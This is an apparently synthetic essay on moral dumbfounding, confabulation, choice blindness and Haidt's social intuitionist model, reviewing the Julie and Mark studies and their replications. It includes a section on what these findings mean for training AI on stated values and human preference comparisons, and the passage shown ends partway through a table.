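# Moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness: what they imply for AI trained on stated human values

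## Stated values, stated reasons and how AI learns from them

When psychologists ask people to explain their own judgments and choices, some show moral dumbfounding, which means they hold to a moral verdict but cannot give a reason for it. Others confabulate, sincerely giving a reason that had nothing to do with what moved them. In choice blindness, people defend an answer that an experimenter secretly swapped for their own. The experiments began as work on self-knowledge and moral reasoning, and psychologists and philosophers still argue over what they show. The findings also matter for AI, because developers train AI systems partly on what people say they value and partly on which of two answers people prefer.

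### A judgment and what surrounds it

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes a company director who has just hired Tim and turned down Arya. She says Tim presented himself more confidently and had more relevant experience on his CV. But Arya did as well in the interview, and her CV showed just as much experience. A bias against non-white candidates, which the director does not know she has, tipped the decision.

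Bortolotti's director judges that Tim should get the job, and the cause of that judgment is the bias. Her stated reason, the one she gives when asked why, is Tim's confidence and experience. That reason rests on a stated value, a general claim about what matters or what is right. The director thinks of herself as an egalitarian, and she would presumably say that a job should go to the best candidate, whoever that is. The same distinctions apply to a moral judgment, which is a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permitted.

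The director's stated value can still be genuine even though her decision did not come from it. A colleague could compare the two CVs and use that value to argue that she chose wrongly. The value may also influence her later decisions more than it influenced this one. The essay *Confabulation*, which discusses a panel member whose preference came from a bias, points out that explaining a half-understood choice connects it to a wider set of values, which then guide what the person does next.

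People can correctly explain what caused a moral intuition, meaning a moral judgment that comes to mind without awareness of any steps that led to it. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) separates two questions that theories of moral judgment try to answer. One is which information about a case moves people, such as whether someone caused a harm and meant to. The other is how people get from that information to a verdict, by intuition or by deliberation. An answer to one does not settle the other. Suppose a man sees a stranger kick a dog, condemns it on the spot, and says afterwards that it was wrong because it hurt the dog. He did no reasoning beforehand, but the dog's pain may well have caused his verdict, in which case his reason is correct. So people's stated reasons can still be correct under the social intuitionist model, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory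 that intuition usually produces the moral judgment and reasoning follows.

A post-hoc reason is one that a person finds after making a judgment and that played no part in producing it. It is a rationalization if the person presents it as what led to the judgment. The director's remark about Tim's experience is a rationalization, but the man's remark about the dog is not, if the pain really did move him.

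### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may want to know what moved the person to act or what favours the act. In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that favours an act, and a motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor, a finance minister, who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing obesity would still be a good reason for the tax, even though it isn't what moved her.

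The corrupt Chancellor presumably knows what she is doing, but Bortolotti describes an innocent case. Freya picks a nightgown because it is the one on her right. Unaware of this influence, she says she picked it because it is softer. It is softer, and softness is a good reason to prefer a nightgown, but it had nothing to do with her choice.

Anyone who checked Freya's reason against the nightgowns would find nothing wrong with it. That check can show whether the reason justifies her choice, but not whether the reason caused the choice. Finding the cause requires changing something and seeing what happens, for example by putting the softer nightgown on the left and watching whether people still take it. This is why the evidence on why people choose as they do comes from experiments, and why a thoughtful, well-argued explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice.

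Conversely, a true explanation of an act may do nothing to justify it. An item's position on a table can cause someone to choose it without justifying the choice. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his having that belief as a third sort of reason, one that explains the killing without supporting it.

A person can have a good reason in mind for doing something and still do it for a different reason. Someone might have two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson used such cases to argue that the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the action.

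The dispute over how wrong people's answers are is partly about what question they think they are answering. Bortolotti imagines three people who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say, "It was the brightest."

- Sylvia really did see that pair as the brightest and took it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself.
- Roberto took it because of where it lay. He is wrong about both.
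- Swati also took it because of where it lay, but she hears the question as a request for a good reason, and so she is not trying to report a cause at all.

A transcript would show the same sentence three times. The example is based on a consumer survey by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and Bortolotti thinks Roberto is the most plausible model of what happened in it. Sandis, in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that much of the psychological literature doesn't distinguish the reasons people act on from the other factors that influence them. On that view, people often correctly report the consideration they acted on but have little idea why it struck them as a reason.

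Sylvia would fit that description. Bortolotti grants the possibility, but adds that the position of the stockings might have caused Sylvia's belief about brightness, in which case she too is ignorant of an earlier cause. That seems right, though the difference between Sylvia and Roberto still matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn what people care about. Sylvia does care about brightness, so her answer is a fair guide to what she would want from a different set of stockings, while Roberto's might not be a guide at all.

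### Three different findings

The experiments on moral dumbfounding, confabulation and choice blindness test different things, and someone could accept one result and doubt the others. Popular accounts often group them together as proof that people do not know their own minds.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, describe moral dumbfounding as keeping a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. The usual test case is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. In their studies, McHugh and colleagues give participants counterarguments to the common objections, then count as dumbfounded only those who choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Haidt and his co-workers, in the definition that Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) quote in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*,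 also required the person to be "stubborn and puzzled". Whether dumbfounded people truly lack reasons is disputed, but they have not misreported anything, and their statement that they can't think of a reason may be accurate.

According to Bortolotti, a person who confabulates must be unaware of some key causes of a choice or attitude and must make a claim about its causes that isn't grounded in the relevant evidence. The person often also forms a further unsupported belief, as the director did about Arya's experience, though Freya did not. People who confabulate believe what they say, so they are not lying. Bortolotti doesn't require the claim to be false, because someone with no access to the real cause might still name it by luck.

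Dumbfounding is better seen as what happens when confabulation fails than as an extreme form of it. McHugh and colleagues remark that people can usually rationalize well enough to avoid being dumbfounded, and the interviews work by rebutting each reason people give until they have none left. A low rate of dumbfounding is therefore weak evidence that people know why they judge as they do, since they may just be good at coming up with reasons.

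In choice blindness, people fail to report that someone has swapped their choice or answer for another, and they often give reasons for the substitute. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) recounts the first such experiment. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the picture. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants reported the switch in only 13% of those trials. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

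The great advantage of this design is that researchers don't need to know why the participant preferred the original face, whereas to show that Freya confabulates, they must know what really caused her choice. The participant never chose the other face, so no reason could have caused that choice. But a swap is an unusual event. It shows that people *can* produce reasons for a choice they never made, but not how often they make up reasons when nobody has tampered with anything. Some of the explanations even seem to carry over from the real choice. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some participants mentioned features that the picture in their hands did not have. People may also notice a swap and not mention it.

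Bortolotti argues that people who confabulate still know what they chose or judged, and are ignorant only of how they came to it. If participants in choice blindness studies really do accept a reversed moral answer as their own, they know their own judgments less well than this implies.

### Learning from words and learning from choices

A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT starts as a language model that its developers train on a very large body of text. They then train it further to behave the way they want, and human values enter this later training in two main ways.

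One way AI systems can learn values is from what people write, such as example answers to imitate, judgements about which acts are wrong, or general principles. In *Constitutional AI*, a method the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on the results. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that this saves human labour but makes the system's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles.

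Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles. Its sources included the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to Fortune (2026). The version Anthropic published in January 2026 also explains the company's reasons for its principles, on the theory that a model has to understand why it should behave in a certain way to cope with situations nobody foresaw. Stated reasons have therefore become training material as well as stated values.

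The other way to train AI on human values is to have people choose between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

1. An annotator, someone whom the developer pays to rate AI outputs, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This is a preference comparison.
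2. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They adjust it so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. They train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it behaved before.

A popular variant drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In their basic form, both methods require only the annotators' choices, though annotators may also write justifications.

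In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for a more structured way to represent values than preferences or text. They argue that preferences record what someone chose but not why, so a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. Text can include the reason, but people asked for their values sometimes give slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or may only show which side they are on.

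If a system learned from many of the hiring director's decisions, its training data would repeatedly show Tim preferred to Arya, and it could pick up the bias even though nobody wrote it down. Her explanations would instead give it text about confidence, experience and the best candidate winning. In practice, the two approaches are also combined. Anthropic explains that Claude itself uses the constitution to rank possible responses, which turns written principles back into comparisons.

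If much of what people say about their values is rationalization, an AI trained on those statements might learn the rationalizations and miss whatever actually guides people's judgments. It could then give the familiar justifications but go wrong in a new case, by following a justification to a conclusion that the people who offered it would reject.

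## The social intuitionist model of moral judgment

Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) is the best-known argument that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards to justify those judgments to others. If Haidt is right, many of the reasons people give for their moral judgments had no part in producing them.

Haidt argued against rationalist theories, which hold that people usually reason their way to a moral judgment. The leading rationalist, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and studied how they argued for their answers. Kohlberg saw people as something like judges weighing a case, while Haidt thinks they are more like lawyers who already have a client. Haidt defines reasoning as conscious thought that proceeds in steps, at least some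 of which the person is aware of. He considers intuition a kind of thinking too, one that comes with a feeling that something is good or bad.

### The six links

The model has six links, or ways that intuitions, judgments and reasons affect one another, within one person or between two. Suppose a woman tells a friend how badly Robert treated her.

1. Intuitive judgment: the woman's verdict on Robert comes to her at once and without effort. If judgments arise this way, distracting people while they judge should make their reasons worse but leave their verdicts alone. On a rationalist theory, the verdicts should suffer too.
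2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments that support the verdict she already has. Haidt expects this to leave signs. People should take a while to produce their first real reason, try to change the facts of the story, and stick to their verdict even when the facts change a lot.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she gives her arguments to the friend. If they work, it is because they make the friend feel differently about what Robert did. They should therefore achieve little if the friend already feels strongly that Robert was in the right.
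4. Social persuasion: the friend thinks worse of Robert simply because she does, without hearing any argument. In one experiment that Haidt cites, people who expected to discuss an issue with someone whose views they knew moved towards those views before the conversation began.
5. Reasoned judgment: someone overrides an intuition by logic alone. Haidt expects this mostly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. A strong intuition should survive, so that the person says one thing and still feels another.
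6. Private reflection: someone thinks a case over, sees it from another side and has a second intuition that conflicts with the first. Abortion may feel wrong to a person who is thinking about the fetus and right when the same person thinks about the woman. The person then goes with the stronger feeling, or uses a rule to choose.

Haidt thinks reasoned judgment and private reflection are uncommon, except perhaps among philosophers. He accepts that both can change a person's judgment, and that one person's arguments can change another's. But he denies that people's private reasoning often directly causes their own moral judgments.

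### Haidt's four reasons for doubt

People evaluate things very quickly. Haidt cites experiments in which seeing a word or face very briefly affected how fast people evaluated whatever came next, which suggests that they begin evaluating within a quarter of a second. People who watch a few seconds of someone's behaviour also form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt suspects that moral judgment works the same way, and that researchers missed this because an interview with a persistent psychologist draws out far more reasoning than ordinary gossip does.

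When people do reason about something they care about, they tend to favour one side. When students with strong opinions on the death penalty read research for and against it, they accepted the studies that supported their view and criticised the rest. Haidt allows that people can reason fairly if they have time, want to be accurate and have no position to defend. He adds that experiments with unemotional, made-up dilemmas may create those conditions and so give a misleading picture of everyday moral judgment.

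His third reason is that people readily make up explanations for their actions when they can't observe the causes, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued about ordinary choices. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgments by drawing on reasons their culture accepts. Young children, for example, often say that something is wrong because the person who did it will get punished. But they also say that hitting is wrong even when nobody punishes it or an adult orders it. So they can't be using punishment as their rule, and may just be repeating what adults have told them.

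Finally, Haidt argues that moral behaviour is more closely correlated with emotion than with skill at reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand that they are hurting people, but they don't care. Patients with damage to one part of the frontal cortex lose much of their emotional response and make disastrous decisions in real life, although Haidt reports that they can still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas. This seems to me to be a problem for him, because if these patients still give normal verdicts, they are better evidence that emotion affects what people do than that it affects how they judge.

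Much of this evidence comes from outside morality, and Haidt offers the model only as a plausible alternative to rationalism. In a study that did test moral judgments, he and two colleagues told Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most people said nobody was hurt, yet they usually still called the acts wrong. Their answers about how much it would bother them to watch predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did.

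That is only a correlation, and Haidt criticizes rationalists for relying on correlations too. In one study, rationalists found that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and they concluded that the belief explains the verdict. The verdict could equally explain the belief, as Haidt points out, and only experiments can settle which came first. Guglielmo describes a family of theories in which the verdict comes first, so that an early sense that someone did wrong affects whether people think that person caused or intended the harm.

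### Can people state the principles they follow?

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, first established which principles people's judgments followed, and then asked whether people could state them. They wrote pairs of dilemmas that differed in a single respect. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, and the man's body slows it enough to save five people. The other versions change one thing about what Evan does:

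- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. People tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, which Cushman and colleagues call the action principle.
- Frank pushes the man with his hands. The contact principle is that harming someone by touching them is worse.
- Dennis diverts the boxcar to a side track, and the lever he pulls also happens to drop the man in front of it. The intention principle is that using someone's death as a means to a goal is worse than causing it as a foreseen side effect.

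In an online study, 332 people rated how permissible each act was. Their average ratings followed the principles in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed participants pairs they had rated in line with a principle, reminded them which act they had rated more permissible, and asked them to justify the difference. The table gives the percentage of the 526 justifications in each category, and some justifications fell into more than one.

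| Principle | Could account for the judgments | Gave a principle that didn't fit | Unsure how to justify them | Denied any moral difference | Claimed a slip or assumed new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 6% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Contact | 60% | 10% | 4% | 13% | 32% |
| Intention | 32% | 16% | 22% | 17% | 29% |

The intention principle is the best evidence here for Haidt's model. People's judgments followed the principle, but fewer than a third of their justifications could account for the pattern. The figure might be even lower in the general public, since a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy, where the principle is well known as the doctrine of double effect.

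Cushman and colleagues found that people claimed to have pressed the wrong button or invented facts about the story after 9% of judgments on intention and contact pairs, but only 5% on action pairs. Some may really have pressed the wrong button, but such slips should be equally common in all three types of pair. The researchers therefore concluded that people made up some of these explanations when they couldn't justify their answers.

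Another worry is that most of the intention pairs produced small differences in ratings, around 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Someone whose ratings differed slightly, largely by chance, would have no principle to report. Cushman and colleagues checked whether the size of the differences explained their results, but the gap between principles remained.

People could often state the contact principle, but many then rejected it. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". People who had consciously reasoned from a principle would be unlikely to disown it minutes later, so these participants probably judged by intuition and worked out afterwards what had moved them. If so, their explanations could be correct about the cause even though they came after the judgment. It is also hard to say what these participants value, because they judged as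 if contact mattered but concluded on reflection that it doesn't.

The action principle fits either theory, because people may have reasoned from it or may have noticed it only when they had to explain their judgments. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it took place.

### Disgust and the severity of moral judgments

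If feelings drive moral judgments, changing how someone feels should change how they judge. Wheatley and Haidt tested this by hypnotizing people to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". People condemned the acts in short stories more severely when the story contained their word. Simone Schnall and her co-workers later found that people also judged more harshly when exposed to a foul-smelling spray. They also tried a filthy desk, a disgusting film clip and a written memory of something disgusting, but these led to harsher judgments only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations.

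Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments, many of them unpublished. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. The published studies averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. Small published studies also reported suspiciously large effects, a pattern that appears when small studies with null results go unpublished. When they corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01, which is effectively zero.

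Later work supports their doubts. In an earlier experiment with 57 people, those who drank something bitter made harsher moral judgments. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports 11 studies that repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in total. The bitter drink led to harsher judgments than a neutral drink did, but not harsher than a sweet one, which is hard to explain by disgust. Overall, the results favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

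People who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.23 in a meta-analysis covering 72,443 people. But that doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may instead feel disgusted more often because they pay more attention to other people's bad hygiene.

These results remove what had looked like some of the best experimental evidence that emotion drives moral judgment. They are weaker evidence against the claim that judgments are intuitive. The disgust in these experiments came from a smell or a drink, whereas Haidt's model is mainly about people's reactions to the act they are judging. An intuition could respond to harm without much disgust. Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which people had to choose between an act of incest and letting someone come to serious harm. People's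 verdicts depended more on which option they thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy. They could have reached those verdicts quickly or slowly, so the study is evidence against emotion as the main cause but doesn't show that people reasoned.

### Evidence that reasoning changes judgments

Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, accept that people have fast moral intuitions but argue that earlier reasoning shapes them. A teacher who is angry with a student for missing an exam may feel sympathy on learning that someone in the student's family has died. People can also influence their intuitions by choosing what they expose themselves to. Students who took a course on racism with an African American professor later showed less negative automatic attitudes towards African Americans. People can use the same control to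 avoid sympathy. Participants who knew they would be asked to help the person in a film preferred an objective version to an emotional one.

Pizarro and Bloom add that people outside the laboratory struggle over moral questions, such as how much to give to charity or whether to have an abortion. Some children become vegetarians in families that eat meat. People may deliberate like this much less often than they make snap judgments, but someone who once thought hard about stem cell research may respond to it automatically for years afterwards. How often people reason is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning affects their moral judgments.

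That seems a fair criticism of Haidt's emphasis, though not of the model itself. Pizarro and Bloom concede that the model allows for almost any relationship between reasoning, intuition and judgment. This makes the model hard to refute, because a change of mind after long thought could count as private reflection, which the model allows. The main disagreement is over how often reasoning changes judgments and how important those changes are.

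In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether arguments could change people's moral judgments. They gave people the story of the brother and sister who sleep together, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had extra time to think. We would expect this result if people were weighing the argument.

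The result has not held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither the argument nor the time made a difference. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small effect, with or without time to reflect. The original paper also reported that solving puzzles that encourage reflection made people more willing to accept harm for the greater good. The original paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed replications, including one in which the puzzles had no such effect.

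Haidt would expect an argument to have little effect in a case like this, because most people already feel strongly that incest is wrong. The failed replications therefore fit his model, but they are less informative about questions people feel less strongly about.

More recent experiments give rationalists better support. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers to a set of 48 dilemmas, and others had to answer with their first reaction. The researchers varied the dilemmas to estimate separately how much people responded to consequences, how much they responded to moral norms such as "do not lie", and how much they simply preferred acting to doing nothing.

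In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but its effects on the other two measures were inconsistent. In the third experiment, people who thought carefully about their intuitions did not become more sensitive to norms, and differences in response time didn't consistently explain the results. So the change in people's judgments seems to have come from thinking about reasons, not merely from thinking for longer.

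The instruction may have worked by making people look for answers they could defend. A norm such as "do not lie" is easy to cite, and the researchers did not control which reasons people thought about. Even so, these reasons affected people's judgments and were not just justifications for judgments they had already made.

### What the model implies about stated reasons

Haidt's model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should make them. He cites evidence that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy, and he recommends talking to wise, open-minded people who will bring out conflicting intuitions. A reason that someone thinks of after making a judgment may still be a good one, and it may change another person's judgment even if it played no part in their own.

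The model gives reason to doubt that people's stated reasons are what caused their judgments, but people can still be right about the cause of a snap judgment, like the man who saw a stranger kick a dog. Guglielmo describes a study about Jenny, who is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. How wrong people thought her action was depended on whether she wanted and expected to burn her partner, and hardly at all on whether the partner got burned. People who explained their verdict by saying that she meant to do it would probably be right. Participants in Cushman and colleagues' study had trouble stating a finer distinction, between intending a death as a means and foreseeing it as a side effect. People may therefore be able to name the broad considerations behind their judgments but miss distinctions that their judgments reliably follow.

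Haidt suggests treating decades of interviews about moral reasoning as a kind of ethnography that records what different communities and age groups accept as grounds for praise and blame. If so, stated reasons would be good evidence of the standards people use to criticize one another and defend themselves. They would be less useful for predicting a judgment that departs from those standards, as when people condemn Frank more for pushing a man than Evan for dropping him, then say that touching the man makes no difference.

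## Moral dumbfounding: judgments kept without reasons

Haidt's model implies that people should sometimes keep a moral judgment even after all their arguments for it have been refuted, because those arguments did not produce the judgment. In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed students and concluded that this happens. Later experiments confirm that some people will say they have no reason for a moral judgment, but researchers disagree about whether those people really have none.

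### Julie and Mark

The best-known story in the interviews, which Paxton, Ungar and Greene later reused, is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during a college vacation. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide that making love would be interesting and fun. Julie already takes birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom too. Both enjoy it. They decide never to repeat it, and keeping the secret brings them closer together. The interviewer then asks whether it was OK for them to make love.

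Haidt and his co-workers designed the story to block the objections Westerners usually raise, and an interviewer playing devil's advocate answered any that participants still raised. If someone worried about inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the two forms of contraception. If someone said the act was disgusting, the interviewer replied that this doesn't make it wrong. The share of participants who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end.

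Participants also discussed Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma and a story about Jennifer, a vegetarian who works in a pathology lab and eats a piece of a human body that the lab was going to throw away. Two other tasks were not about morality. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilized cockroach in a glass of juice and invited the participant to drink, then argued with anyone who refused. Participants defended their verdicts on Heinz fairly well, but on incest and cannibalism they more often said the act was "just wrong" or admitted they had no reason.

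McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that this evidence was thin for an idea that influenced two decades of moral psychology. The final sample was 30 people, and the study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, only in a 29-page university report, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy's *Moral dumbfounding* (2000). Haidt and his co-workers also didn't say how many people they considered dumbfounded. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, a critical paper, puts the rate implied by the interviews at 68%, counting everyone who had not accepted the siblings' act by the end. That figure is an upper limit, because someone can hold out against an interviewer and have a good reason for doing so.

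### Did participants believe that the act was harmless?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman, who wrote that critique, start from a strict definition of dumbfounding. Suppose Cassie eats tuna only if no dolphins died to catch it. A colleague, Bernie, gives her a can without the usual label and explains that dolphins don't associate with this kind of tuna. Cassie would seem unreasonable for refusing it only if dolphins were her sole objection and she believed Bernie. She might doubt his research or have a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues. Royzman and colleagues suspected that Haidt's participants had similar doubts and unanswered objections.

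In their first study, 24 students read about Julie and Mark and rated how believable the story's claims were, from 0 to 100. They believed that the siblings would keep their secret (an average of 83), but were much more doubtful that the siblings would never do it again (37), that sex would not harm their relationship (25), or that it would have no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these claims below 40.

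The second study was an interview modelled on Haidt's. Of the 28 students, 21 disapproved of the siblings' act. They chose their reasons from a list of five about harm, and could add their own. The interviewer then went through the precautions Julie and Mark had taken and concluded that "no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement beginning "I don't have a strong reason at this point". They also frowned and said they were confused. By Haidt's criteria they looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 then answered that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

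Participants gave up some reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Two items on the list said that the siblings *could have* harmed themselves or those close to them. Risking harm can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. Ten students had also objected that incest breaks a moral rule, which need not depend on harm, yet seven of them later said they had no strong reason. The researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 people, who all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm was possible.

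This is good evidence that an interviewer can make people look dumbfounded when they aren't. It is less clear how often that happened in Haidt's interviews, because nobody knows his interviewer's exact words, and because someone with a weak reason could honestly say they had no *strong* reason. The students' explanations for dropping their reasons are also somewhat suspect, because the students were talking to a researcher who had just caught them in an inconsistency.

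The students gave several reasons at the start of the interview and almost none by the end, but their verdicts did not change, so anyone who recorded only the verdicts would have missed the difference. What the students said about their reasons depended heavily on what they thought the interviewer would accept.

In the third study, 53 students gave their verdict in one survey and answered questions about their beliefs in another, four weeks later. Royzman and colleagues counted a student as having no reason to condemn the act only if the student met two conditions. The student had to believe that the act did no harm, and also had to think it acceptable to break a moral norm for fun when nobody gets hurt. Fourteen students met both conditions, and ten of them thought the act was OK, as one would expect. The researchers interviewed the other four:

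- One decided that the act was OK after all.
- One decided that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody.
- One explained that he had only meant that society disapproves of incest.
- One kept his verdict, along with the beliefs that left it unsupported.

That last student was the only dumbfounded person among the 53, a rate of 1.9%. Royzman and colleagues add that this isn't significantly greater than zero, but that is a strange test to apply, because a single genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding exists. The result suggests that dumbfounding in this strict sense is rare.

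### Asking people to admit that they have no reason

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, looked for a measure that other researchers could use. They took Haidt's three moral stories and added a version of the footbridge dilemma, in which Paul pushes a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. When they tried out the materials, some people objected to Jennifer's meal because the donors had left their bodies for research, not to be eaten. The team therefore rewrote the story to say that the bodies had been left for the researchers' general use.

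They began by interviewing 31 people face to face. They counted someone as dumbfounded if the person admitted having no reason, or said something like "it's just wrong" and then added nothing when pressed. For the incest story, 18 people (58%) met this standard, 11 decided that the act was OK, and only two gave reasons against it. The cannibalism story dumbfounded 11 people, the trolley story three and the Heinz story none. Across the four stories, dumbfounded people laughed more than twice as often as people who gave reasons, and they spent more time in silence. They evidently felt awkward, but people would probably also feel awkward if the interviewer kept dismissing reasons they did have.

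To reduce the social pressure, the researchers moved the task to a computer, where 72 students read the same stories and rebuttals and were then asked how the behaviour could be wrong. For the incest story, 75% chose the answer "Incest is just wrong". Most also chose the equivalent answer for the other stories, including 63% for Heinz, the story that had dumbfounded nobody in the interviews. McHugh and colleagues suspected that offering this answer had made it seem acceptable, so they replaced it with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Of another 72 students, 25% chose the new answer for the incest story, as did 16% of 101 people recruited online.

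Others claimed to have a reason but then typed only that the act was wrong, or that the two were related. Counting them too raises the rates to 43% and 28%. Whether to count them depends on whether "they're brother and sister" is a reason. Royzman and colleagues think it usually is, because it is shorthand for a rule against incest. In their third study, students who gave answers like this were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody.

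### Accepting a reason and judging for that reason

Royzman and colleagues set aside anyone who accepted a reason that could justify the verdict. McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that people will happily accept a reason that had nothing to do with their judgment. In their example, John suggests going for a swim, and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the place crowded. Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!", although he had made his decision before hearing that reason.

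McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to write down their reasons straight after reading about Julie and Mark, before seeing any rebuttals. They excluded a participant only if the person wrote a reason about harm or norms and also endorsed that reason when asked about it directly. In a first study of 110 people, 20 said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. None of the 20 counted as dumbfounded under Royzman's rule, while eight did under the new one.

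Two further studies, of 111 and 502 people, added a test of consistency. The researchers argued that if people condemn the siblings because their act might do harm, they should also condemn boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and risky activities in general. Only one of the 111 people mentioned harm, accepted it as a reason and applied it consistently. But the test is too strict. Someone can think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for a night's fun without thinking that rugby is wrong, because damaging a family relationship is a different kind of harm from a sports injury. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

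They have a better argument based on the people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. In the study of 502 people, 125 saw nothing wrong, and 66 of those (53%) accepted a reason that Royzman counts as grounds for condemning the act. The smaller studies produced similar figures. In a 2023 paper, McHugh and colleagues describe this as a false exclusion rate of 50% for Royzman's rule, compared with less than 10% for their own.

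Those percentages show that people can expect an act to do harm and still not condemn it. Finding the same expectation in someone who does condemn the act is therefore weak evidence that the expectation explains the verdict. The percentages do not mean that half of the people Royzman's rule excludes were dumbfounded. Someone who thinks the act was fine can't be dumbfounded about why it was wrong, so excluding such people hides no cases.

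McHugh and colleagues also noticed that the final interviews in Royzman's third study put people under pressure. Before the interviews, four of the 53 students disapproved without any supporting belief, and the number fell to one only after a researcher had pointed out their inconsistencies. Social pressure might lead people to come up with reasons as well as to hide the ones they have.

I think both rules miss a distinction. Someone who has a relevant belief but thinks the interviewer has ruled it out isn't dumbfounded, while someone who recognizes a reason only when a researcher suggests it arguably was. Royzman's rule excludes both people, and McHugh's can count both as dumbfounded if the first didn't write the belief down. Neither group changed people's beliefs about harm to see whether their verdicts changed too, which would be the direct way to test whether those beliefs caused the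 verdicts.

### From 68% to almost nobody

The study of 502 people allows several definitions to be applied to the same answers. The figures in the table are for the incest story and are percentages of all participants.

| Who counts as dumbfounded | The 502 participants | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who still calls the act wrong after the rebuttals | 71% | 68% in the interviews of 2000 |
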